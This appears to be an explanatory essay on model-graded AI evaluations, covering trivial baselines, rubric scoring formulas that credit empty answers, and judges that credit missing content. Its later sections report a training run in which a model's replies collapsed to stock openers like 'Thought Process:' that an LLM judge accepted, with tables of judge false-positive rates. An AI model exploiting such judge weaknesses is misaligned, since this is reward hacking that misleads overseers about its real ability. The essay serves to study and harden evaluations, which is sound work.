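# Trivial baselines and the validity of model-graded evaluations

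## What a model-graded evaluation claims, and what a trivial baseline tests

A model-graded evaluation is a test of an AI system in which a language model assigns the score. Developers use these tests when no answer key exists, for example to rate the helpfulness of a chatbot's advice or the coverage of a research report. The grading model and its instructions are together called the judge. Many judges use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, usually weighted.

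A trivial baseline is the score a procedure earns on a test without having the ability or disposition being tested. The procedure can be as simple as returning an empty string to every question. Machine learning researchers have long used similar baselines, which have shown that a system could do well on some well-known tests for the wrong reasons.

### One evaluation, from prompt to headline number

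*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework that grades outputs against rubrics. It demonstrates the framework on a prompt for an essay explaining the causes and effects of the Industrial Revolution. The rubric has five criteria: Causes (30 points), Effects (30), Structure (12), Britain (8) and Errors (−15). An essay earns credit for meeting the first four, which are positive criteria, and loses 15 points if it has the fault named in Errors, a negative criterion.

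Suppose a chatbot answers with an essay. The framework sends the essay to the judge five times, once per criterion, so that one strong feature is less likely to affect the verdicts on other criteria. Each time, the judge receives the essay, the criterion and its type, and decides whether what the criterion describes is present. It answers "met", "unmet" or, rarely, "cannot assess", and adds a sentence or two of explanation. For a negative criterion, "met" means that the essay has the fault.

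A formula then turns the verdicts into a number. Write w for the weight of a criterion and v for its verdict, with v = 1 for "met" and v = 0 for "unmet". The score is

sum of (v × w) ÷ sum of the positive weights,

with any result below 0 raised to 0. The positive weights here add up to 80. If the judge finds causes, effects and structure in the essay, no treatment of Britain, and an error, the essay earns (30 + 30 + 12 − 15) ÷ 80, or 0.71. Without the error it would earn 0.90.

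The headline number averages such scores over many prompts. On ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with 931 criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch scored the same reports from OpenAI's DeepResearch at 0.620 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.771 with Gemini 3 Flash. Readers will probably take either figure to mean that the system covers most of what an expert would want to see, but the evidence for that claim consists of 931 verdicts from another model.

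### Why people use judges, and the three formats

Older benchmarks mostly asked for short answers that a program could check. For longer outputs, researchers often used metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap with a reference text. Neither approach works for many open-ended requests. For example, one item in MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Many different answers would be good, and they may share few words. Human raters can judge them but are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) therefore examined language models as substitutes and set out three grading formats that are still in use.

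In single-output scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, which on MT-bench is a number out of ten. Rubric grading is a more detailed version. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), benchmarks for instruction-following, research replication and medical chat have adopted rubric grading, and developers also use the verdicts on each criterion as rewards in training. Single-output scoring is cheap, but its absolute scores may shift when the judge model changes.

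In pairwise comparison, the judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. This makes small differences easier to see. However, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, and the order of the answers can affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases.

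In the remaining format, the judge also sees a reference answer to compare against. This helps most when correctness matters. In a small test with ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference answer that GPT-4 had produced beforehand.

The evaluation format affects how a judge rates an empty answer. In a pairwise comparison, the judge has a real answer next to the empty one, so the difference is hard to miss. A judge that scores a single output has only the empty answer and the instructions.

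### Validity

Measurement theorists apply the word "valid" to a particular interpretation and use of a score, rather than to the test itself. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) follows one of these theorists, Michael Kane, and discusses two benchmarks that a developer might use to judge how safe a model is. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels them safe or unsafe. AgentHarm measures how far a model, acting as an agent, carries out harmful tasks. Among the 18 models compared, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score (0.89), yet it recognised only 4% of the harmless R-Judge records as harmless, the worst result of all. Both numbers can be good measures of what their benchmarks target, but a developer can't infer general safety from either one alone.

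*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for inferring an agent's ability from its grade. Outcome validity holds when an agent gets a positive grade if and only if it did the task. Task validity holds when an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure.

SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real software bugs, gives a small example of failing outcome validity. The grader runs unit tests on the agent's patch, but those tests can miss edge cases. A patch may therefore pass them all and leave the bug in place, in which case the grader wrongly marks the task as done.

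Task validity fails in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change. The correct outcome is an unchanged ticket, so an agent that returns nothing passes. Such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks. The grader judges the outcome correctly, but an agent can reach it without knowing the ticket rules.

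Both conditions also apply to model-graded evaluations. A judge that credits an essay for discussing Britain when the essay does not violates outcome validity. A criterion that a response can meet by saying nothing violates task validity, even if the judge applies it without error.

### What agreement with people leaves open

The usual argument for trusting a judge is that it agrees with human raters. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 raters, mostly graduate students, on MT-bench answers from six chat models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. Random votes would agree 50% of the time. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) similarly defends using three judges at scale because their agreement with experts is within the range of agreement between experts.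 The reported values run from 0.77 to 0.84 on κ, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

These results are respectable, but an agreement rate is an average over the sampled outputs, and the MT-bench sample consisted of models' attempts to answer the questions. A judge could agree with people on 85% of ordinary answers and be wrong about every blank one. If blanks made up 1% of the sample, its overall agreement would be 84.2%. If the sample contained no blanks, its agreement would be 85%, and the evaluation would provide no information about how it grades them.

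Excluding blank answers is common and often sensible. Rao and Callison-Burch removed 24 blank submissions before comparing a judge with human graders on college chemistry answers. The judge matched the graders on 80.7% of 819 decisions, a figure that covers only students who wrote something.

A judge that can separate two decent answers may still fail to notice an empty one. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality, which is some evidence that blanks would be easy to catch. But those comparisons were between two real answers, so it is risky to assume the same of a judge that sees one blank output and a list of criteria. It is riskier still because researchers have since found constant replies, unrelated to the question, that win high marks from judges of this kind. Grading some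 blanks would easily settle the matter.

Agreement also differs from validity in a more general way. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a good judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant property alone and change its verdict when an edit changes that property. A judge that always returns the same verdict meets the first requirement perfectly. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims overreach their evidence, with human annotators deciding which edits should change the verdict. On average, the judges kept their verdict in 94.5% of the cases where they should have, but changed it in only 31.9% of the cases where they should have.

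The same paper reports that a simple predictor using only the surface form of the two answers reproduces 67.4% of MT-bench's human votes. Some of this agreement may reflect real quality, since surface features such as length can correlate with it. But a judge could reach the same level of agreement without assessing quality, so an agreement rate is less impressive when compared with 67.4% than with 50%.

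### The logic of a trivial baseline

That surface-only predictor is a trivial baseline, and the reasoning behind it is general. A score is evidence of an ability to the extent that the score is more probable with the ability than without it:

strength of evidence = P(score | ability) ÷ P(score | no ability).

When a procedure that plainly lacks the ability reaches a score, the chance of reaching that score without the ability is no longer small for any system that might behave like that procedure. The score alone therefore cannot be evidence of the ability. Other evidence, such as reading the outputs, may still show that a particular system has it.

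The most familiar trivial baseline is chance level in multiple choice. Guessing among four options yields 25% on average, so a score of 27% is unimpressive. A slightly stronger baseline always gives the most common label, which beats guessing when the labels are uneven. Under some scoring rules, a fixed answer can score surprisingly well. On R-Judge, always answering "unsafe" outscores five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested.

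Guessing and constant answers ignore the input. In 2018, two groups tested a more revealing baseline, a classifier that is given only part of the input. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Since the answer depends on how the two sentences relate, a classifier that isn't given the premise should have little basis for an answer.

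In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the test items correctly on SNLI, a large and popular dataset, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a more varied successor, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

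The way the datasets were made explains this. Crowd workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and they fell into habits. They often contradicted a premise by adding a negation. When they needed a sentence that followed from the premise, they made the details vaguer, so that a dog became an animal. When they needed one that might or might not be true, they often invented a purpose. For a picture caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker added that she was doing it to provide for her family. A classifier could learn these habits from word counts.

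Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural version of the experiment on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model beat the most common label on six of them. Four of the ten show the range of results (test accuracy in percent):

| Dataset | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Best published result at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
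| SNLI | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| SPR | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| SciTail | 60.0 | 66.6 | 77.3 |
| SICK | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |

On SPR, a model that never saw the premise did better than any published system. Poliak and colleagues concluded that always guessing the most common label was too weak a baseline, and asked that future dataset reports include a hypothesis-only one.

Researchers now use trivial baselines to test evaluations of agents too. In some benchmarks, a judge must find the step where a failed agent run went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares judges with rules that use only a step's position. When few failures have a real decisive step, the labelled step is usually the one where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step is almost always right.

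### What the baseline does not show

A high baseline score shows that a shortcut exists, but not that any given system uses it, as *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) stresses. Gururangan and colleagues partly addressed this by splitting the SNLI test set. The best of three strong models scored 93.4% on items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on the crowd workers' habits. That may well be true, but the remaining items could also be harder for other reasons. A more direct test changes the cue in an item while keeping the correct answer the same. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with records of agent failures, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue.

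It is easier to read too much into a low baseline score than into a high one. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a version of SNLI with a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The two words together reveal the label, but neither does alone. A model that sees only one sentence therefore cannot exploit the code, while a model that sees both can get a perfect score without understanding either.

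Their example is artificial, but real data contain milder cases. On the original SNLI, their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so one word solved 15% of the items that had looked hard. Given the noun "camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children near cameras in the training data tend to smile. A person would see no contradiction between a camera and a crying boy.

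In a model-graded evaluation, each trivial baseline tests only one shortcut. If an empty string scores zero, the judge does not reward empty answers, but it may still reward a fluent paragraph on the wrong subject.

A low baseline also does not show that a test can detect the ability when it is present. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that hypothesis-only models do poorly on its dataset, but in the later rounds a strong model given both the premise and the hypothesis did little better. In the extreme case, a judge that answers "unmet" to every positive criterion gives zero to both an empty string and an excellent essay on the Industrial Revolution.

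## How rubric wording and scoring formulas give points to an empty answer

If a judge that never misjudges what an answer contains still gives points to an empty answer, the points must come from the wording of the rubric or from the formula that turns verdicts into a score. The score floor is the score given to a null output, such as an empty string.

An invented example will help. An adult asks how to take paracetamol for a headache, and the rubric has three positive criteria and two negative ones:

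- states a correct dose (+5)
- states the daily maximum (+3)
- explains when to see a doctor (+2)
- recommends a dose above the safe maximum (−4)
- claims that alcohol never matters with paracetamol (−2)

The positive weights add up to P = 10. The negative weights, ignoring their signs, add up to N = 6.

### Three formulas, two floors

Let p be the points an answer earns on the positive criteria, and n the total size of the faults in it. An empty answer has p = 0 and n = 0.

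Some evaluations give credit for every fault that an answer avoids. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a training reward of this kind:

(p + N − n) ÷ (P + N).

An empty answer scores N ÷ (P + N), which in the example is 6/16, or 0.375. This does not affect the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, because all the weights in their datasets are positive, so N is zero and the formula gives an empty answer a score of zero. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula as a baseline and codes an avoided fault as 1, so a rubric that lists faults can give points to an empty answer.

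*Autorubric* instead subtracts points for faults. In the same notation, its formula is

(p − n) ÷ P.

An empty answer scores 0 under this signed formula. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) also uses it, as does *RuACT* (2026), a paper on training models with rubrics.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, get the same result by a different route. Their judge counts an avoided fault as a fulfilled criterion, so the fulfilled weight is p + N − n. They then subtract a reference offset, which is the total weight of the criteria that an answer fulfils when the thing described is absent. In the example the offset is N, and they take it off the denominator too:

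(p + N − n − N) ÷ (P + N − N) = (p − n) ÷ P.

The table applies both formulas to five possible answers.

| Answer | Credit for avoided faults | Signed points |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.375 | 0 |
| Earns 2, commits both faults | 0.125 | −0.4 |
| Earns 5, commits the 2-point fault | 0.5625 | 0.3 |
| Earns 5, commits both faults | 0.3125 | −0.1 |
| Earns all 10, commits neither fault | 1 | 1 |

The two formulas give very different numbers, but they rank answers to any one question in the same order, because multiplying a signed score by P, adding N and dividing by P + N converts it into the other kind. Under both, an answer scores higher than an empty one if and only if p is greater than n.

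The choice of formula can change which model ranks higher when scores are averaged over questions. For example, two questions might both have P = 10, but one has N = 6 and the other has no negative criteria. In signed points, model X scores 0.5 on the question with negative criteria and 0 on the other, while model Y scores 0 and 0.4. X has the higher average, 0.25 to 0.20. With credit for avoided faults, the averages become 0.344 for X and 0.388 for Y, so Y ranks higher. The credit raises an empty answer's score on the question with negative criteria and shrinks the differences between answers there.

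Training is less sensitive to the choice of scoring formula if it compares each answer only with other answers to the same question. The method in *RuACT* subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This cancels both the extra points and the change of scale, apart from the effect of a small constant in the divisor. The points given to an empty answer are mainly a problem for people who read the scores.

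### When silence should win

The answer that earns 2 points and has both faults recommends an overdose. Someone who follows it could be seriously harmed, whereas someone who gets a blank reply will probably look elsewhere. The blank reply should therefore rank higher, and it does under both formulas. A formula that ignored the negative criteria would give the dangerous answer 0.2 and the blank one 0.

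The same ranking is an error when the faults are minor, because few users would prefer a blank reply to a correct answer with small flaws. Suppose the weights stay the same, but the 4-point fault is long-windedness and the 2-point fault is a stray emoji. An answer that gives the correct dose but commits both faults scores 0.3125 under one formula and −0.1 under the other, while a blank reply scores 0.375 and 0.

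Weights like these are realistic. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of about 110,000 questions with rubrics, and they also published a prompt for generating penalty criteria. The format example in that prompt gives a wrong output format −10, the heaviest penalty allowed, and a missed constraint −8. A rubric writer probably chooses weights by comparing the criteria with one another. But the formula also uses the weights to compare each answer with no answer at all, which the writer may never have considered. The writer can easily check this by asking, for each fault, whether a user would rather have nothing than a correct answer with that fault.

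An empty answer can also do harm. If a user describes the symptoms of a heart attack, a clumsy instruction to call an ambulance is far better than a blank reply. A rubric writer can penalize the omission with a negative criterion, such as "fails to tell the user to call an ambulance". If the scoring formula allows negative totals, an empty answer then starts below zero.

### Clipping, and what HealthBench does

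Many evaluations clip negative scores to zero, either for each answer, as *Autorubric* does, or only for the final average.

Suppose a model scores 0.3 on one question and −0.4 on another. If the evaluation clips each negative score to 0 before averaging, the model gets 0.15. If it clips only the average, the model gets 0, because the average is −0.05. If the model had left the second answer blank, it would have scored 0.15 under either method. Clipping each answer therefore treats a harmful answer as no worse than a blank one, while clipping the average preserves the difference unless both averages are at or below zero.

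Fan and Yoon also clip each answer's score. Published accounts of HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria, differ on whether it does the same. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives pseudocode that clips each response's score. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which sets out the official protocol, clips only the average. Under that protocol, each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a conversation's score is the sum of the signed points it receives divided by the total positive points available, so the score can be negative. Every conversation counts equally in the average, however many criteria it has.

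HealthBench very likely clips only the average score, not each response's score. Fan and Yoon report an accuracy score of 0.00 for LLaVA-OneVision on HealthBench-Hard, a subset of 1,000 conversations. If the benchmark clipped each response's score, the model could get 0.00 only by scoring above zero on almost no conversations. A simpler explanation is that the model's average was negative and the benchmark raised it to zero.

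With a perfect judge, an empty answer to a HealthBench conversation scores 0 if it meets no positive criterion and commits no fault. Yazdani and colleagues instead report the percentage of criteria satisfied, which is 58.8% for Qwen3.5-4B before their training. If this percentage counts avoided faults as satisfied criteria, as the paper's reward does, an empty answer would get credit for the faults it avoids. The percentage is not comparable with an official HealthBench score.

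### Scales and pass rules

On a scale from 1 to 5, the lowest mark is 1, so dividing by 5 gives an empty answer a score of 0.2. Subtracting 1 and then dividing by 4 corrects this to 0. Uncorrected, the score is even higher if the judge also rates faults on this scale, with 5 for complete avoidance. An empty answer to the paracetamol question would then earn 1 on the positive criteria (total weight 10) and 5 on the negative ones (total weight 6). Dividing the weighted marks by the maximum gives (10 × 1 + 6 × 5) ÷ (16 × 5), or 0.5. The same correction lowers this to 0.375, which is again the credit for avoided faults.

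Some evaluations count an answer as a success if it meets at least one criterion. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) does this for replies to students who refuse to work, withdraw or become upset. Its criteria are alternative approaches drawn from case studies of what helped such students. *TutorCaseBench* argues that requiring several would favour broad, abstract replies over those that apply one approach clearly. This is a sensible reason, but under this rule one badly worded criterion is enough for a perfect score. If a rubric for a student who refuses to continue includes "does not press the student", a blank reply meets that criterion and counts as a complete success. In a weighted average, the same criterion would contribute only its own weight.

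If an answer must instead meet every criterion, a single criterion that requires content is enough to fail an empty answer. An empty answer still passes a rubric made up entirely of prohibitions.

Rubrics with only negative criteria have a related problem. P is zero, so the signed formula is undefined, and the formula that credits avoided faults gives an empty answer N ÷ N, a perfect score. Li and colleagues' penalty prompt produces such rubrics, but its instructions for writing them include omissions, such as a missing component, among the faults, and an empty answer commits these.

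### Criteria that an empty answer meets

So far, the empty answer has met none of the positive criteria and committed none of the faults. Different wording can change both. Let V be the weight of the positive criteria that an empty answer meets, and O the size of the faults that it commits. The floors become

(V + N − O) ÷ (P + N) with credit for avoided faults, and

(V − O) ÷ P with signed points.

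The next table changes one criterion of the paracetamol rubric at a time.

| New wording | Floor with credit for avoided faults | Floor with signed points |
|---|---|---|
| None (original rubric) | 0.375 | 0 |
| +5: "If the answer gives a dose, the dose is correct" | 0.6875 | 0.5 |
| +3: "Does not mention prescription painkillers" | 0.5625 | 0.3 |
| +2: "Is calm and free of jargon" | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| −2: "Fails to mention alcohol" | 0.25 | −0.2 |

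The conditional criterion distorts the scores most here. An empty answer gives no dose, so it gives no incorrect dose, and a judge who reads the criterion literally has to mark it as met (a vacuous truth). Under both formulas, the empty answer now scores higher than one that states the correct dose but is wrong about alcohol, which still scores 0.5625 or 0.3.

The best fix is to require the content, as in "gives a dose, and the dose is correct". Letting the judge answer "not applicable" and dropping the criterion from the total is worse. The empty answer then scores 0 in signed points, but P falls to 5, so an answer that states the daily maximum and explains when to see a doctor scores 5/5 without giving a dose, which is the hardest part of the question.

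A criterion such as "does not mention X" is a negative criterion worded as a requirement. If its weight is positive, an empty answer earns credit for it even under the signed formula, which normally gives nothing for avoiding a fault. An empty answer can therefore score above zero even on a dataset with only positive weights. Mahmoud and colleagues took their rubrics from *RubricHub*, and the prompt that generated *RubricHub*'s positive criteria includes a format example with weights of 10, 8, 7, 6 and 5. The 6-point criterion requires that the response contain no contradictory options or logical confusion. An empty answer meets it and scores 6/36, or 0.17. The 5-point criterion requires a concise, clear answer without redundant explanations. If the judge also accepts the empty answer on this criterion, the score rises to 11/36, or 0.31. The example only illustrates the format and is not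 a rubric from the dataset, but a model that imitates it could easily write similar criteria.

Criteria about tone and format are also awkward. It is unclear from the wording whether an empty string is, for example, calm or in the user's language, so two careful judges could reasonably disagree. The rubric's author has to decide, for instance by adding that a response without relevant text fails every criterion of this type.

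Vague verbs in a rubric let nearly empty answers earn points. Fan and Yoon discuss a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. A response can meet the criterion "considers the patient's location" just by remarking that guidelines differ between regions, but that remark wouldn't meet the criterion "asks for the patient's location". Changing the weight of the first criterion wouldn't help, because the same response would still earn whatever the criterion was worth.

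Negative criteria that penalize omissions lower an empty answer's score. For example, Fan and Yoon's six-criterion template for biomedical questions penalizes a missing or generic rationale. An empty answer has no rationale, so its score falls below zero before clipping. This penalty helps prevent empty answers from earning points, but it can count the same omission twice if a positive criterion already rewards the rationale.

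### Verdicts that mean opposite things

For a negative criterion, a judge can mark either whether the fault is present or whether the answer avoided it. Under the grading prompt of Li and colleagues, the judge marks whether the fault is present, because it must decide whether the criterion is met, "not whether the response is good or not". A concise answer therefore gets "false" for "is overly verbose", which adds nothing to the score in a signed formula.

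Yazdani and colleagues also ask their judge whether a pitfall is present, but their code scores "not present" as 1, so a blank reply can earn credit. However, in the prompt they tell the judge to report a pitfall as present if the response leaves out something the pitfall requires, so a blank reply gets no credit on criteria about omissions.

Fan and Yoon tell the judge to mark a criterion about an undesirable condition as fulfilled when the answer avoids that condition. This instruction alone would give points to an empty answer, but the reference offset in the scoring formula removes them. Readers therefore need both the judge's prompt and the formula to work out an empty answer's score.

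A mismatch between the judge's prompt and the scoring formula can reverse the ranking of answers. Suppose a developer changes the prompt so that the judge marks avoided faults as "met", but keeps the signed formula. The empty paracetamol answer then "meets" both negative criteria and scores −6/10, or −0.6, while the answer that recommends an overdose "meets" neither and scores 0.2. No program would report an error, but the developer could find the problem by grading one blank answer.

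### Designs that block the credit

One remedy, used by Fan and Yoon, is to have the judge give three scores for each criterion and count only the lowest. The scores measure whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether there is evidence to support it. An answer without a dose scores zero on the second, so it no longer earns points for the criterion "if the answer gives a dose, the dose is correct".

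The reference offset can deal with disguised prohibitions if someone recognises them, because it depends on what a criterion means rather than on the sign of its weight. One version of the paracetamol rubric gives 3 points for "does not mention prescription painkillers". If the offset includes this criterion along with the two faults, it comes to 9 and leaves 7 points to earn. The empty answer then scores 0, and an answer that gives the correct dose, is wrong about alcohol and does not mention prescription painkillers scores 3/7, or 0.43.

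A gating criterion decides whether the other criteria count. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) describes one from an assessment of German university students. Human raters first judged whether a student had engaged seriously with the task and had not missed the subject entirely. Responses that failed this test received the lowest value on every other criterion. Some of the 631 responses contain no characters, and one of the other criteria is whether the argument is coherent, consistent and free of contradictions. Without the gate, a literal-minded rater could give a blank page credit for having no contradictions. The gate prevents this by setting the floor at zero, however the other criteria are worded. Serious but weak responses are still scored on the other criteria, and raters let responses through the gate in 94% of cases.

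Blocker criteria are stricter because they also reject serious attempts that fail on something essential. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 physics research projects, requires an agent to submit numerical results and a paper. A program checks the numbers against reference values, and a judge checks the blockers, which cover what the project needs to be scientifically valid. A submission that fails any of these checks scores zero. Otherwise, the judge rates each remaining criterion from 0 (absent or incorrect) to 2, and the score is the weighted average of these ratings. An agent that submits nothing fails the numerical check, so it can't earn points for things like having no invented results in its paper.

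Scoring this way loses detail at the bottom of the scale. No system that You and colleagues tested passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts, so even the best system scored zero at least 122 times, the same as an empty submission would. This is reasonable if the aim is to count publishable papers, but a developer who wants to know whether a system is getting closer to producing one would also need the separate verdicts.

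Dhole and colleagues argue that a flat list of weighted criteria cannot express prerequisites, alternatives or overrides, so they have language models translate rubrics into Python programs. One line of such a program can give an empty answer zero. But on HealthBench, their best programs picked the better of two responses only 53% of the time, compared with 52% for a judge using ordinary rubrics and 64% for GPT-5.5 without any rubric. One generated program also declared a maximum of 20 points when its parts added up to 19. Code can reliably detect a blank answer, but a judge still has to decide whether a fluent answer is off topic, so a gate for off-topic answers depends on the judge's accuracy.

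## How judges credit content that is not there

The calculations so far assumed a judge that reads every answer correctly. Real judges sometimes give a criterion a high score even though the response leaves out the information or action that the criterion requires, which Fan and Yoon call vacuous credit.

The main example is the stent patient mentioned earlier. The response should have asked where the patient lives, but it only mentions regional differences and gives no checkup schedule. The judge still gives it credit for the location criterion. The mistake is easy to understand because the response contains a sensible sentence on the right topic, although not the question the rubric requires.

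A judge can credit missing content because the criterion is loosely worded or because the judge carelessly misreads a clear one. Fan and Yoon use the same term for both cases, but clearer wording fixes only the first.

Fan and Yoon count credit as vacuous only when the required content is completely missing. A response that states the wrong dose still contains a dose, so a judge that accepts it has made an ordinary mistake about correctness.

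### Deleting what the criterion asks for

If a judge credits a response because it contains the required content, deleting that content should remove the credit. Fan and Yoon tested this on 1,000 responses that had been marked correct while they were training a model. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each response. In one copy, it deleted everything that could satisfy a chosen criterion and kept the generic statements. In the other, it deleted generic statements and kept the required content. Two judges then graded the originals and the copies. The table shows award retention, the share of criteria credited in the original that the judge still credited after the edit.

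| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A perfect judge would have 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last.

The last column is included because an award can disappear for reasons unrelated to the missing content. Any deletion shortens the response and may leave an awkward join, and a judge may give a different verdict when it grades the same text twice. The same is true when generic statements are deleted, but the judges then withdrew only 7% and 5% of their awards. Deleting the required content instead raised the loss by 11 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini. The content therefore affected both judges' verdicts, but most of their awards did not depend on it.

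The test relies on GPT-5.5 to make the edits correctly. If it overlooked a phrase that still meets the criterion, the judge was right to keep the award, and the test wrongly counts this as a failure. Complete deletion is difficult. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had models delete single facts from clinical notes, and a checking panel approved only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal. In most of the rejected cases, the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

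Suppose that 44% of Fan and Yoon's deletions left the required content in place, the same share that failed in the clinical notes, and that the judges kept those awards as often as they did after the generic deletions. By this rough calculation, the judges would have kept 73% and 50% of the awards for content that was really gone, so editing errors on this scale would shrink the effect but leave it large.

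The test also can't separate vague criteria from careless judging, because the generic statements that remain after the required content is removed may literally meet a vague criterion.

These percentages also don't estimate how often judges give vacuous credit to ordinary answers, because the responses came from a model in training and had all already been marked correct. Some of the credit they received was probably vacuous before GPT-5.5 deleted anything.

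### Replies with no content at all

Fan and Yoon's edited responses were still on topic, but Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied replies that contain nothing of use. They came across the problem while training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions with the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The training run collapsed, and the model's replies suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). On 5,000 other questions, the trained model replied with only "Thought Process:" 94.26% of the time. Nearly all its other replies were also stock openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these replies as correct.

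Zhao and colleagues then ran a systematic test with ten fixed replies: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each as the answer to about 18,000 questions from five datasets. Three of the datasets contain mathematics problems: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (harder school problems) and AIME (olympiad-level problems). The other two, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning, contain general questions.

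The task should have been easy, because the judge received the question, a reference answer and the reply, and only had to say whether the reply's final answer matched the reference. The general-purpose models were also instructed to say "no" if a solution was unclear or incomplete. None of the ten replies contains an answer, so every "yes" is a false positive.

The table gives each judge's false positive rate, averaged over all replies and datasets, and its highest rate for any one reply on any one dataset. The last column shows how well the judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers, measured by κ, which corrects for chance agreement. Zhao and colleagues did not report κ for o1 or Claude Sonnet 4.

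| Judge | Average false positives | Worst case | Agreement with people (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
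| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |

Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are models that their developers trained specifically to check answers.

Agreement with people is a poor measure of these failures. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted more than four times as many empty replies. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports a similar warning from Google that a lenient judge can look accurate if most of the test items are valid. Google therefore recommends chance-corrected statistics, but κ is one of these and did not reveal the problem here. The sample also has to contain the kind of answer on which the judge fails.

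The averages hide large differences between replies and datasets. Claude Sonnet 4 never accepted a blank space on Multi-subject RLVR but accepted it for 57.7% of the MATH problems. On AIME, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and "Solution" 0.1% of the time. Testing a judge with one null output on one dataset could therefore make it look much more or much less reliable than it is.

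Blocking the ten known replies would not solve the problem, because new ones that work are easy to find. Zhao and colleagues found some by searching 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to the English openers. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." as the answer to half of the GSM8K problems.

### Why a judge might accept an empty reply

A larger judge does not necessarily produce fewer false positives. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest had the fewest false positives, but its agreement with people was too low (κ = 0.10) for it to be useful as a judge. False positives rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

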